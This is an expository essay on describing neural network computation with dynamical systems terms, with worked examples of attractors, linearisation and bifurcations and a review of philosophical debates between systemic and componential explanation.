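# Componential and systemic dynamical descriptions of neural network computation

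## Dynamical systems terms and the two kinds of description

An artificial neural network is a large set of simple units, each with a number called its activity. Units change one another's activity through weighted connections. Researchers can study such a network as they would a pendulum, by finding the rule that determines its next state from its current one and working out what states the rule leads to over time. Dynamical systems theory is the mathematics of such rules. Neuroscientists apply it to brains, and researchers who want to know how trained networks compute apply it to artificial networks.

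A dynamical description of a neural network can be systemic or componential. A systemic description explains behaviour using variables of the whole system, without referring to what the parts do. For instance, it might describe a single attractor towards which all the activity moves. A componential description explains the same behaviour in terms of parts, each with its own dynamics and function, and how they combine. Which description suits real networks is partly an empirical question, but both use the same small set of dynamical systems terms.

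### States, trajectories and attractors

The state space of a network with N units has N dimensions, and each point in it is one possible pattern of activity across the whole network. As the activity changes, the network's state moves through this space along a path called a trajectory. A recurrent neural network (RNN) computes its next state from its current state and input, using the same weights at every step, and its trajectory runs through time. In a language model, one can also follow the state from token to token or layer to layer.

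The standard equation for an RNN in continuous time is

τ dx/dt = −x + W r + W_in u + b, with r = f(x).

Here x is the vector of the units' internal activities, and r is the vector of their outputs. A nonlinear function f, often the S-shaped tanh, converts x to r. The matrix W holds the connections among the units, W_in holds the connections from the external input u to the units, b is a constant bias, and τ sets how fast x changes. The term −x is a leak that makes a unit's activity decay to zero when nothing else drives it.

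A network of one unit is enough to illustrate most of the terms. Suppose the unit excites itself with weight 2, has τ = 1 and has no bias, so that dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) + u. With no input, the right-hand side is zero at x = 0 and x = ±1.915. These are fixed points, states that the dynamics leave unchanged. From any positive starting value x moves to 1.915, and from any negative one to −1.915. Those two states are attractors, and the starting states that lead to each form its basin of attraction. The fixed point at zero is unstable, since the smallest push sends x toward one of the attractors, and it marks the boundary between the basins. The unit can store one bit because it stays at whichever attractor it reaches.

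Besides points, attractors can be lines or rings of stable states, which can hold a graded quantity such as a position or a heading, or limit cycles, in which the activity repeats periodically (Fakhoury, Turner and colleagues, 2025, *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain*).

### Linearisation

Researchers search numerically for the fixed points of a trained network with hundreds of units because they can't read them directly from its equation. They hold the weights and the input constant and adjust the state x until its speed of change is as close to zero as they can get it. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* minimises q(x) = ½‖dx/dt‖² and repeats the search 300 times for each point. It counts a state as fixed if q falls below 0.0001 and as "slow" if q falls below 0.01, though these cut-offs are conventions. *Emergence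 of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* uses a simpler method, which starts the network in 20 different states and lets it run until its activity settles. This method can find only stable points, because a running network moves away from unstable ones.

A small displacement δ of the state from a fixed point x* approximately obeys the linear equation dδ/dt = Jδ. The matrix J (the Jacobian) contains the sensitivity of each unit's rate of change to each unit's activity. For the RNN above, J = (−I + W D)/τ, where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of f at the fixed point. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* calls D the gain matrix. A unit passes signals on strongly where its response curve is steep and hardly at all where it is flat.

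The eigenvectors of J are directions in which a displacement grows or shrinks without turning, and the eigenvalues are the rates. The displacement shrinks if the eigenvalue is negative and grows if it is positive, while a complex pair of eigenvalues makes the state spiral. If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, the fixed point is stable. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle, which attracts along certain directions and repels along others. In the one-unit network, the eigenvalue is +1 at zero and about −0.83 at each attractor. In a network that updates in discrete steps, displacements instead shrink where the eigenvalue's magnitude is below 1, grow where it is above 1, and roughly persist where it is about 1 (*Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network*).

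In continuous time, eigenvalues near zero matter most for memory. A textbook integrator, a unit with firing rate r, feedback weight w and input I, obeys τ dr/dt = −r + wr + I, so its eigenvalue is (w − 1)/τ. With τ at 100 milliseconds and w at 0.99, the trace of a past input fades over about 10 seconds, a hundred times more slowly than it would without feedback. At w = 1 exactly, the unit adds up its input and keeps the total. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) interprets the slow directions around the fixed points of its trained networks as dimensions that integrate inputs and hold them.

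The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies linearizing around a fixed point, because it shows that the dynamics nearby have the same qualitative form as their linear approximation. It applies only to hyperbolic fixed points, which have no eigenvalue whose real part is exactly zero. A line or ring attractor has a zero eigenvalue along its length at every point, so the theorem does not cover the structures that theorists most often invoke to explain graded memory. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) acknowledges this gap and reports that it has not seemed to cause much trouble in practice, though that does not guarantee it never will.

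### Why a constant input acts as a parameter

A constant input u pushes the state and also changes the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the fixed points, even though u does not appear in the Jacobian and the weights stay the same. The input moves the fixed points, and at their new positions the units are on different parts of their response curves. This changes the slopes in D, which the eigenvalues depend on.

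Suppose the state of the one-unit network is in the lower attractor and u rises slowly from zero. The attractor and the unstable point move towards each other until they meet near x = −0.88, at u ≈ 0.53, and vanish. This is a bifurcation, a change in the number, kind or stability of fixed points or attractors. The state then jumps to the upper attractor. If u returns to zero, both attractors exist again but the state remains in the upper one, so the input has stored one bit in the network.

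A statement about a network's fixed points is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the input. The networks in *Emergence of belief-like representations* could receive an odour, a reward or no input, and the search for fixed points covered only the no-input case, because an odour or a reward always changes the correct belief in that task. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* gives each network a separate constant input for the context and linearises once per context, so one set of weights yields several linear systems. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* includes a network with 15 tasks, in which one input marks the current task and the inputs change abruptly between phases of a trial but stay constant within each phase, apart from noise. Each phase then has its own fixed points, which can be compared across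 phases and tasks.

Brains offer a rough parallel. In a 2005 experiment reviewed by Fakhoury and colleagues, Wills and co-workers accustomed rats to a square and a circular enclosure for six days, then put them into intermediate, roughly octagonal shapes. In four of the six animals, the place cells, neurons that fire at particular locations, had developed distinct patterns for the square and the circle, and they switched abruptly from one pattern to the other across the intermediate shapes. Leutgeb and colleagues found more graded transitions in a similar experiment the same year. One would expect an abrupt switch if the gradually changing input carried the state across a basin boundary or through a bifurcation, and a graded transition if a single attractor moved continuously with the input. The switch alone does not show whether a boundary crossing or a bifurcation occurred, but in an artificial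 network one can tell by locating the fixed points at each step of the input change.

### Systemic and componential description

In *Mental Machines* (2019), the philosopher David Barack treated the two forms of dynamical description as rival ways of explaining the mind. Componential dynamicism, as he called it, focuses on the parts of a cognitive system that fill functional roles in producing a cognitive phenomenon. He argued that neuroscientists already explain in this way. Systemic dynamicism leaves out the role of the parts.

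His example of a systemic description is a model of finger movements by Haken, Kelso and Bunz. A person who wags both index fingers in time can move them as mirror images or in parallel. Both patterns are stable at low speed, but as the speed rises, the parallel pattern becomes unstable and the movement switches to the mirror pattern. The model has a single variable, the relative phase φ between the fingers, which moves downhill on the curve V(φ) = −a cos φ − b cos 2φ. The ratio b/a falls as the speed rises. The curve always has a minimum at φ = 0, the mirror pattern, but has one at φ = π, the parallel pattern, only while b/a is above ¼. The model explains the switch with one variable and one bifurcation, without describing muscles or nerves.

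In a note in *Mental machines*, Barack imagines a mechanical device that moves the fingers in place of the muscles and produces the same movements. The relative phase would follow the same course, so the systemic description would be the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires adding a function for the forces on the fingers, which is already a step towards describing the parts. Even this fails if muscles and machine exert exactly the same forces in all contexts. Barack answers that the variables still refer to different things, organic causes in one case and artificial ones in the other. This reply is weaker than the rest of the note because it locates the difference in the interpretation of the equations rather than in the dynamics.

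He treated purely systemic and purely componential descriptions as the ends of a scale, and expected most dynamical descriptions to lie between them. His example is a car, which can be described systemically, componentially, or with a mixture in which some terms stand for properties of the whole car and its surroundings and others for properties of its parts. It is therefore better for an experiment to ask how much of a network's behaviour one can predict from separately studied parts, and what one must add about the whole, than to ask whether the network is componential.

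Barack treats both componential and systemic descriptions as dynamical. *Adolescent Emotional Maturation through Divergent Models of Brain Organization* instead contrasts a "componential computational account", in which the brain consists of modules with specific functions, with a "dynamical systems perspective", and so treats only systemic descriptions as dynamical.

### Three senses of "component"

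The word covers at least three things in work on neural networks, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

A component may be a physical group of units. This sense is closest to traditional neuroscience, which *Beyond the evoked/intrinsic neural process dichotomy* describes as splitting a cognitive process into subfunctions and assigning these to brain regions or networks. In an artificial network, the natural test is to lesion (silence) the group and see which computations fail.

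A component may also be a subspace, a set of directions in state space along which activity evolves more or less independently of the rest. Each direction can involve every unit. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) studies networks whose weight matrix has low rank, so the recurrent connections can drive activity only within a few directions. Activity outside these directions obeys dx/dt = −x, so it decays to zero regardless of what happens inside them and adds no fixed points. A network of a thousand units can therefore compute in two dimensions, with every unit taking part in both. Its components are then subspaces rather than groups of units, and a lesion to any group would probably disturb both dimensions.

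A component may also be a feature of the dynamics, such as an attractor, a saddle or a boundary between basins. Barack (2020), in *Mental Kinematics*, allows for components of this kind. For example, the threshold at which a decision process ends can have its own function, such as starting a movement. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, call features that several tasks share dynamical motifs. A ring attractor that stores an angle in two different tasks would be one. Several features can share the same units and dimensions. The one-unit network above has two attractors and a boundary between them, all along one line.

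Conversely, the same kind of dynamics can occur in different physical parts. In the notes to *Mental machines*, Barack compares two brain areas in which activity builds up to a bound and then triggers a choice. In the lateral intraparietal area, firing rises fairly continuously over hundreds of milliseconds within a single trial. In the anterior cingulate cortex, activity builds up over tens of seconds and many trials, through a series of brief bursts with rising peaks. He counts these as the same dynamical system in different physiological mechanisms, but notes that researchers still dispute whether neurons in the lateral intraparietal area behave this way.

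A physical group of units can also lack dynamics of its own. Any group trivially defines a subspace, the one spanned by its units' axes, but if activity in that subspace depends at every moment on the other units, studying the group alone will not reveal what it does in the network.

### A worked example

Two coupled equations make the difference between parts and whole calculable. They are an illustration, not a model of any trained network:

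dx/dt = x − x³ + cy
dy/dt = y − y³ + cx

Scientists who study tipping points in climate and ecology use equations of this family. On its own, each variable has attractors at +1 and −1 and an unstable point at 0, so it behaves much like the self-exciting unit. The number c, here zero or positive, sets how strongly each variable pushes the other towards the same sign as itself.

At c = 0 the system has four stable states, (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). It is two independent one-bit memories. One can describe x without mentioning y, so a componential description leaves nothing out.

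With coupling, the states in which the signs agree move outwards to x = y = ±√(1 + c), and their eigenvalues, −2 − 2c and −2 − 4c, become more negative as c increases. The states with opposite signs move inwards to x = −y = ±√(1 − c). The Jacobian there has diagonal entries 1 − 3x² = −2 + 3c and off-diagonal entries c, so its eigenvalues are −2 + 4c and −2 + 2c. The first reaches zero at c = ½, and beyond that the opposite-sign states are saddles.

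| c | Signs agree: position (eigenvalues) | Signs differ: position (eigenvalues) | Stable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±(1, 1) (−2, −2) | ±(1, −1) (−2, −2) | 4 |
| 0.2 | ±(1.095, 1.095) (−2.4, −2.8) | ±(0.894, −0.894) (−1.2, −1.6) | 4 |
| 0.6 | ±(1.265, 1.265) (−3.2, −4.4) | ±(0.632, −0.632) (0.4, −0.8) | 2 |

At c = 0.2 the system has the same number of attractors and can still store two bits, but the basins have changed. Without coupling, y always ends at −1 if it starts at −0.1. At c = 0.2, from the same start, it ends at −1.095 if x starts at −1 and at +1.095 if x starts at +1. The bits are also no longer equally secure. A sudden push of about 0.7 flips y when its sign differs from that of x, but it takes a push of about 1.3 when the signs agree. This case belongs in the middle of Barack's scale because the system has two recognisable parts but its description needs a correction for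 their interaction.

Treating the neighbour as an input gives the correction exactly. According to *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements* (2021), a single element dx/dt = −x³ + x + r has two stable states only when r is between −√(4/27) and √(4/27), or about ±0.385. In the network model in *Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks* (2019), an element's effective r also depends on its neighbours' states. When influence runs one way only, treating the neighbour as an input is sufficient, and *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate* (2019) derives the driven element's shifted threshold from the equilibrium of the element that drives it. If x drove y but y did not influence x, x would stay at ±1 and y would lose its independent bit at c ≈ 0.385.

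When the two variables influence each other and c is above ½, the system as a whole retains only one bit. Adding the two equations shows that x + y can never change sign, since its rate of change is x + y multiplied by another factor. At c = 0.6, every starting state with x + y above zero ends at (1.265, 1.265), and every one below zero ends at (−1.265, −1.265). The system retains only the sign of the sum, so a systemic description in that one variable is enough to predict the outcome completely. The equations for the parts have the same form as before, and without the coupling each variable would again be a memory.

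Studying the parts one at a time can give the wrong answer here. If x is held fixed at 0.632 with c = 0.6, y has an eigenvalue of −2 + 3c = −0.2 at y = −0.632. So y returns after a small push, and the opposite-sign state appears stable. When x is also free to change, a small rise in y raises x, which raises y further, and the pair leaves the state at a rate of +0.4.

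## Philosophical arguments for describing the whole or the parts

### One state moving through one space

Around 1990, some philosophers began to argue that artificial neural networks had brought a new kind of explanation into psychology. Van Gelder (1991), in *Connectionism and Dynamical Explanation*, contrasted it with three older kinds that the philosopher John Haugeland had distinguished. The first derives an event from a general law. The second appeals to a structure, as when the shape of an eggshell explains why it withstands pressure on its ends. The third describes what each part of a thing does and how the parts work together, as a mechanic would explain a car engine. Haugeland called the third kind "systematic", but despite the similar name it is componential rather than systemic.

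Van Gelder's fourth kind, dynamical explanation, leaves out how the system is built. For the engine, it would track temperature, cylinder pressure and revolutions per minute, and describe how a change in one affects the others. These quantities are not parts, because a mechanic cannot separate them from the rest of the engine as he could the carburettor.

A dynamical description of a neural network tracks the activities of all the units and explains the network's behavior by the shape of its trajectories through state space. One of van Gelder's examples is the Hopfield network, which settles into one of several stored patterns. It settles into a particular pattern because it started in that pattern's basin of attraction. This explanation mentions no individual unit or series of operations. On this view, thinking is a change in the state of the whole system, with no internal step at which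 one component completes an operation and passes the result to the next.

He argued that explaining a network by its parts would help little, because the parts are too many and too alike, and because some important quantities, such as the "energy" that falls as a Hopfield network settles, do not belong to any part. The first reason applies only if the parts are single units, since groups of units, subspaces and attractors may still be few and distinct. He granted that one might go on to use the parts to explain why the state follows these trajectories and not others, but he thought the dynamical explanation was valid without this. His 1991 argument therefore defends systemic explanation as legitimate without ruling out componential explanation.

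Philosophers have described the same sort of network both as a whole and in terms of its parts. Jeffrey Elman trained recurrent networks to predict the next word of a sentence, and plotted their hidden activity using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activity varies most. Van Gelder takes the plots to show the network's whole state, and argues that the network predicts well because its trajectory has encoded the sentence so far. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, uses one of these networks as an example of explanation by parts. Elman identified three operations in it, which determine whether a noun is singular or plural, whether it is subject or object, and whether a verb takes a direct object. Each operation is spread across the hidden layer, with no unit of its own, but Zednik still counts them as components of a mechanism.

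The two philosophers can agree about everything the network does and still disagree about whether a direction in state space can be a component. One could test this by pushing the state along the direction for number and checking whether the network then makes errors only about number. This would be a better test than lesioning a group of units, which would not settle the question.

### The Watt governor

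Van Gelder went on to defend the dynamical hypothesis, a larger claim that natural cognitive systems are dynamical systems of certain kinds and are best understood through dynamics. In the loosest sense, anything that changes over time is a dynamical system, including a digital computer. *The third contender* (Eliasmith, 1996) sets out the narrower sense that van Gelder and his co-author Robert Port intended, in which all the variables change continuously and simultaneously, and each influences how the others change. Van Gelder and Port also expected a model with few variables to reproduce the qualitative dynamics of the brain. Van Gelder's cognitive system included the body and environment, which formed "a single unified system" with the nervous system.

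None of this requires a systemic description, since Barack's componential dynamicism is also compatible with the hypothesis. Van Gelder's argument against describing the parts relies more on his comparison of two ways to keep a steam engine at a steady speed.

In James Watt's governor, the engine's flywheel turns a spindle with two hinged arms that carry metal balls. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens. Van Gelder compared this with an imaginary computational governor that would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction, adjust the valve and start again. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, reports that van Gelder thought four features usually go together: representation, computation, step-by-step operation and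 "homuncularity", which means having little agents inside, each responsible for one operation. The computational governor has all four, while Watt's, on van Gelder's account, has none. If minds are more like Watt's device, the search for inner agents with separate jobs is misguided.

The argument is that cognition consists of continuous, simultaneous and mutual change, that such change has no separate steps, and that it therefore has no separate parts. One can accept the first two claims and still reject the conclusion, because a part can have its own job without doing it at a separate time. Bechtel makes this objection using the governor. The valve controls the flow of steam, the flywheel turns, and the arms convert the flywheel's speed into an angle that the linkage can use. To explain why the governor needs arms, one has to say what they do. Bechtel agrees with van Gelder that these jobs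 do not match the steps of the computational governor, and thinks this is a useful warning to researchers to find out what the parts of a brain do instead of assuming that they correspond to the steps in a description of the task.

A little mechanics makes the point more precise. Let θ be the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω the speed of the engine. A simple model is

d²θ/dt² = n²ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − h dθ/dt
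J dω/dt = k cos θ − F.

Here n is the gear ratio, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms, h is the friction on them, J is the inertia of the flywheel, k is the strength of the steam and F is the load. If the engine speed is constant and high enough to lift the arms, they settle at the angle where cos θ = g/(ln²ω²). So the arms have their own dynamics, which one can study by disconnecting the engine and turning the spindle with a motor.

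When the two are connected, the engine may not settle. Linearising around the steady speed ω₀ shows that it is stable only if the friction h is greater than 2F/(Jω₀). With less friction, the speed oscillates more and more widely, although the arms would settle at any fixed speed. The oscillation is a property of the loop, so a study of the arms alone would miss it. But someone who knows the parts and how they connect can calculate when it will occur from the friction of the arms, the inertia of the engine and the load on it.

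Parts that influence each other simultaneously are therefore still parts, though strong enough influence can make them useless as independent units of explanation. The variables in the previous section's pair of coupled equations still worked as two memories at a coupling of 0.2, but as only one at 0.6. The equations were equally "coupled" in van Gelder's sense in both cases.

Isaac argues in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation* that philosophers have relied too much on intuitions about simple devices such as the Watt governor. He proposes analog computers as a better comparison, particularly the MONIAC, which models an economy with flowing water. The water flows through the whole machine at once, but the tanks and channels represent different things. The governor can also be interpreted in more than one way. Baltieri (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, describes it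 using active inference, a theory that treats systems as if they were making and correcting predictions, and emphasises the theory's value as a modelling tool. If one device can be described in such different ways, we cannot tell from its workings alone which kind of description we need for a mind.

### Finger coordination

The Haken–Kelso–Bunz (HKB) model of finger-wagging is a better example for the systemic side because it predicts real behaviour with one variable. The relative phase φ between the fingers obeys

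dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

Since sin 2φ = 2 sin φ cos φ, the right-hand side equals −sin φ (a + 4b cos φ). It is zero at φ = 0 (the in-phase or mirror pattern) and at φ = π (the anti-phase or parallel pattern). If b/a is above ¼, it is also zero at two further points, where cos φ = −a/(4b).

A fixed point is stable if the derivative of the right-hand side, −a cos φ − 4b cos 2φ, is negative there. At φ = 0 the derivative is −a − 4b, which is negative for all positive a and b, so the in-phase pattern is always stable. At φ = π it is a − 4b, so the anti-phase pattern is stable only while b/a exceeds ¼. The two further points are unstable and mark the edges of the anti-phase basin. As b/a falls towards ¼, they approach φ = π from both sides, and the anti-phase pattern becomes unstable when they reach it.

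| b/a (with a = 1) | Rate of return to in-phase | Rate of return to anti-phase | Anti-phase basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 104° to 256° |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 120° to 240° |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 146° to 214° |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | none (moves away at 0.2) | none |

The ratio b/a represents the inverse of movement frequency, so someone who starts in anti-phase and speeds up moves down the table. The model implies that this person will eventually switch to the in-phase pattern. As the switch approaches, fingers knocked out of the anti-phase pattern should take longer to return to it, and smaller knocks should be enough to push them into the in-phase pattern. Slowing down again does not reverse the switch, because a state already in the in-phase basin stays there. Zednik notes that this hysteresis is one of the model's testable predictions.

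Zednik also traces how the model became the standard example. Van Gelder introduced it to philosophers as an illustration of the dynamical approach, and later writers used it to support general claims about what dynamical explanation is. The model is appealing because both φ and b/a describe the movement itself, and because variants of the equation apply to animal gaits, speech and coordination between two people. Scott Kelso called it a general principle of pattern formation that holds whatever the elements are.

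Zednik classes this as covering-law explanation, in which a scientist explains an event by deducing it from a law and the starting conditions. A common objection is that the law only describes the phenomenon. Defenders reply that the equation also covers cases nobody has observed, such as the effect of a sudden push on one finger. The philosopher Carl Craver answers replies of this kind by arguing that a law can predict such cases correctly without showing why it holds or when it would stop holding. One cannot tell from the HKB equation alone whether a new system will obey it. One also needs to know that the system consists of coupled oscillators.

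Haken, Kelso and Bunz also derived the phase equation this way. They modelled each finger as an oscillator, with position x₁ or x₂, and coupled the oscillators with a force of the form (dx₁/dt − dx₂/dt)[α + β(x₁ − x₂)²], with α negative and β positive. If both fingers swing with amplitude A and the phase changes slowly, averaging over a cycle gives the phase equation, with a = −α − βA²/2 and b = βA²/8. The anti-phase pattern is then stable while A² is greater than −α/β. People make smaller movements as they speed up, so A shrinks until the pattern becomes unstable. The systemic equation is thus derived by averaging a componential model.

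The model is therefore a good example of systemic description but weak evidence that systemic description is the only kind available. In *Mental machines*, Barack says that Kelso "would probably endorse parts", since Kelso also studies how neural mechanisms produce the dynamics that the HKB model captures. Kelso believes in dynamical laws that underlie many complex systems, but he treats the dynamical systems as mechanistic parts. Barack so exempts him from the criticism of systemic dynamicism, even though Kelso's model is the usual illustration of that view.

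### Structured thoughts without strict rules

Barack makes another exception for Terence Horgan and John Tienson, who developed their view in the 1990s. They agreed with van Gelder that the mind is a dynamical system and that classical cognitive science, which they defined as the manipulation of symbols by exceptionless rules, cannot account for it. But they kept a language of thought, in which mental representations have a sentence-like structure. They replaced strict rules with competing "cognitive forces", which push a thinker towards certain thoughts or actions, other things being equal. For example, someone who wants coffee will tend to make some, unless it is late, the milk has run out, or the phone rings. No finite list of exceptions seems to complete the rule. One could picture the tendency as a pull on the state of a dynamical system that other pulls can overcome.

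In *Mental machines*, Barack says only that their view differs substantially from other dynamicist views, and sets it aside, probably because it gives thoughts a sentence-like structure. A systemic description leaves out what the parts do, but the parts of a sentence-like thought matter. "Ann trusts Bob" and "Bob trusts Ann" have the same words in different roles, so a theory that predicts different behaviour from these two thoughts has to refer to their constituents. But these constituents need not be parts of the network. If each whole thought corresponded to one point in state space, its structure would lie in how such points relate to one another, and a lesion would not isolate a subject or a verb.

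The computer scientist and philosopher Eric Dietrich argues in his editorial *Dynamic Systems and Paradise Regained, or How to avoid being a calculator* that their book presents a false dichotomy, since problems with classical cognitive science do not show that the dynamical approach is right. Researchers could, for instance, use structured representations for higher cognition and a different approach for perception and movement. He also calls their version of classical cognitive science a straw man, because a subfield already studies defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion such as "Tweety can fly" is withdrawn when one learns that Tweety is a penguin. He considers "cognitive force" a placeholder that names the fact that mental tendencies have exceptions, with no theory of how they arise.

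This last objection is the most damaging. Dietrich acknowledges that Horgan and Tienson want to combine structured representations with dynamics, but finds no explanation of how they would do so. Without a rule for how the forces add up, one cannot derive which tendency will prevail in a given case.

Dietrich is less persuasive when he says that dynamicists have no working model of any aspect of cognition. His claim depends on counting all connectionist models as computational, but van Gelder's 1991 examples of dynamical explanation were connectionist networks that already worked. Dietrich also suspects dynamicists of wanting to keep the human mind special, which has no bearing on whether their theories are true.

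### Decomposition and localisation

Bechtel's argument for describing the parts starts from how biologists work. He and Robert Richardson had described a strategy that combines decomposition, dividing what a system does into simpler tasks, with localisation, finding the components that carry them out. The first attempt is often crude, as when Paul Broca assigned articulate speech to one area of the frontal cortex in 1861. Carl Wernicke's work in 1874 pointed to several language tasks in different areas, which one can imagine as a chain. Later researchers usually also find feedback among the components, and arrive at what Bechtel and Richardson call an integrated system.

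The components of an integrated system need only "first-order independence", meaning that one can say what each does even though the others modify its activity. Bechtel's example is the macaque visual system, in which Daniel Felleman and David van Essen identified 32 regions and roughly 300 connections. These are about a third of the possible connections, and most run in both directions. Researchers nonetheless find that different regions deal with colour, shape and movement. Bechtel says holists compare their view only with sealed-off modules and overlook integrated systems.

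Bechtel had in mind an argument by Guy van Orden and colleagues against inferring parts from brain damage. If one patient loses ability A but keeps B, and another loses B but keeps A, neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation and often infer two separate pathways. Van Orden and colleagues objected that this inference assumes a separate cause for every separate effect, and Bechtel grants that a double dissociation alone is not enough to establish separate pathways. In 1996, David Plaut and colleagues produced double dissociations by damaging a single connectionist network. Bechtel adds that this was possible only because different regions of the network did different work. He may be right about the network, but he needs evidence beyond the dissociation, since he has already granted that a dissociation alone is not enough.

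Bechtel's evidence from trained networks is a 1991 experiment by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto. They built a system of three separate networks, plus a gating network that determined which of them responded to each input. The system had to report either the identity of a letter or its location. During training, a network without hidden units came to handle location, and one with hidden units came to handle identity. The designers had not specified this division of tasks, but they had built the separate networks in advance. The experiment therefore shows that learning can assign tasks to existing compartments, but not that a single undivided network would develop compartments on its own.

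### Dynamical descriptions of mechanisms

Bechtel treats dynamics as a tool for studying mechanisms that researchers have found by other means. Zednik goes further, arguing that dynamical equations can themselves describe the parts of a mechanism, what they do and how they are organised. In his view, mathematics is a language, and a differential equation may describe a law or a mechanism depending on how one interprets its terms.

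He gives two examples. The first is a model by Esther Thelen and colleagues of a mistake that infants make between about seven and twelve months of age. If an experimenter hides a toy several times at place A and then at place B, in full view, the infant often still reaches for A. The model has a field of activation u(x, t), with a value for each location x, and the infant reaches wherever activation crosses a threshold. It obeys

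τ du/dt = −u + S + g,

where g stands for how strongly points in the field excite or inhibit one another. The input S is the sum of the permanent layout of the task, the cue on the current trial and a memory of earlier reaches. Zednik treats these three inputs as the operations of a mechanism. Changing g turns a model infant that makes the error into an older one that does not.

The philosopher Joel Walmsley had classed the same model as a covering-law explanation, because it is a single equation from which one can deduce behaviour. Zednik replies that the number of equations is irrelevant, and that Thelen and colleagues wanted to explain reaching by simpler processes, which they hoped to locate in the brain. That describes their aim more than what they had achieved. The three inputs are separate terms, but the field that combines them is one coupled whole, and its location in the brain was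 still speculative. The model belongs somewhere in the middle of Barack's scale from systemic to componential.

Randall Beer's simulated agent is the stronger example, because every equation is known. The agent moves left and right to catch circles and avoid diamonds, which fall towards it one at a time at constant speed. Its recurrent network has seven sensory neurons, five interneurons and two motor neurons, with weights produced by simulated evolution. Before catching or avoiding an object, the agent moves back and forth beneath it, as if scanning it. Nobody designed this scanning, and one cannot read it directly from the model's 16 equations.

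Beer split the system into the embodied network and the environment. For each relative position of agent and object, he calculated the horizontal velocity at which the agent would settle if its sensory input stayed constant. The resulting map has regions where the agent would move towards the object and regions where it would move away. He then drew the agent's actual paths over the map. The agent turns round when its path stays long enough in a region for the opposite direction, and overshoots when it crosses such a region too quickly. Scanning is a series of these turns and overshoots. Altering the map changes behaviour predictably. Enlarging the central region at the expense of those around it leads the agent to catch more objects, and shrinking it leads the agent to avoid more.

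Zednik uses Beer's work to answer a worry that Andy Clark and Michael Wheeler raised about continuous reciprocal causation, in which each part of a system constantly changes the others and is changed by them. Wheeler argued that the more of this causation a system has, the harder it is to assign distinct roles to its parts. Beer's network and its environment influence each other in this way, yet Beer still explained what each contributes.

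Beer's example is a fair answer to the claim that reciprocal causation makes decomposition impossible, but it is an easy case. The environment in the model does almost nothing by itself, because the object falls at a fixed rate and the agent's position is just the sum of its movements. A network in which two complex, recurrent subsystems drive each other would be a harder test.

Beer's analysis of the inside of the network is closer to such a test. He made a separate velocity map for each of four interneurons, leaving out the fifth because it seemed to play no significant role. The sum of the four maps only approximates the map for the whole network, because the motor output is not a linear combination of the interneurons' outputs. The difference between the sum and the whole directly measures how much a description by parts leaves out. Zednik admits that it is an open question whether methods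 like Beer's will work in larger and more realistic systems.

### Barack's schema

In *Mental machines*, Barack proposes a general form for such explanations, based on how neuroscientists already explain decisions. They divide a cognitive capacity into functions, describe each function mathematically, and then look for a neural system whose dynamics fit the same description. This explains the capacity by its parts, which are identified by their dynamics.

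His main example is a task in which an animal watches a cloud of flickering dots and judges which way most of them are moving. One function is to accumulate evidence about the direction, and another is to stop when the evidence reaches a bound. In a simplified form, the accumulated evidence r changes as

dr/dt = sE − λr + noise,

where E is the momentary evidence, s its weight and λ a leak that makes old evidence fade. The decision comes when r reaches the bound, unless the display disappears or something else ends the trial first. The equation says what to look for in a neuron. Its activity should rise smoothly at a rate that depends on the strength of the motion, and should be able to turn round if the evidence changes sign. A neuron that stays in the same state while the evidence changes is not integrating. Barack adds that a statistical correlation between a neuron's firing and some variable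 is not enough to show that signalling the variable is the neuron's function. One must also model the neuron's dynamics.

Barack compares the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) with the anterior cingulate cortex, where the build-up is slower and occurs while an animal searches for food in one patch after another. According to the *Mental machines* notes, a model with more neuronal detail would show the difference between the two areas, whereas a model that follows only the growing peaks in the cingulate can use the same mathematics as for LIP. Predicting the effect of a drug or a lesion would require the more detailed model.

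Under the schema, an explanation can also identify the right functions but assign one to the wrong part of the brain. On the dispute over LIP, Barack cites Kenneth Latimer and colleagues, who argued in 2015 that on single trials many LIP neurons jump abruptly from one firing rate to another. If the jumps come at different moments on different trials, their average looks like a smooth rise. If Latimer and colleagues are right, the animal might still accumulate evidence, but LIP would not be the part that does it. Barack says that this does not affect his purpose, since he is only illustrating how such explanations work. But it does weaken LIP as evidence that brains have a component of this kind.

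He also applies the schema to attention, through the divisive normalisation model. A cell's response is its own input, raised to a power, divided by a constant plus the summed inputs of a pool of cells. When the constant is large the pool hardly matters, and when it is near zero the pool largely determines the response. The component's function therefore contains a term for other components, as in Bechtel's integrated systems. Recording the cell alone cannot reveal this function, although it can be stated exactly.

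### Attractor landscapes as modules

Holists can reply by pointing to work in Kelso's tradition, which Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein cited as evidence that a growing minority of cognitive scientists had given up mechanistic explanation. Zednik agrees with them about the HKB model and claims only that other dynamical explanations are different. He also allows that a pluralist may count both covering-law and mechanistic explanations as genuine. So at least one successful explanation in the field is systemic, and an underlying mechanism does not make its predictions any worse. Describing the muscles and nerves does not help someone who only wants to predict the fingers' phase, until the equation stops working.

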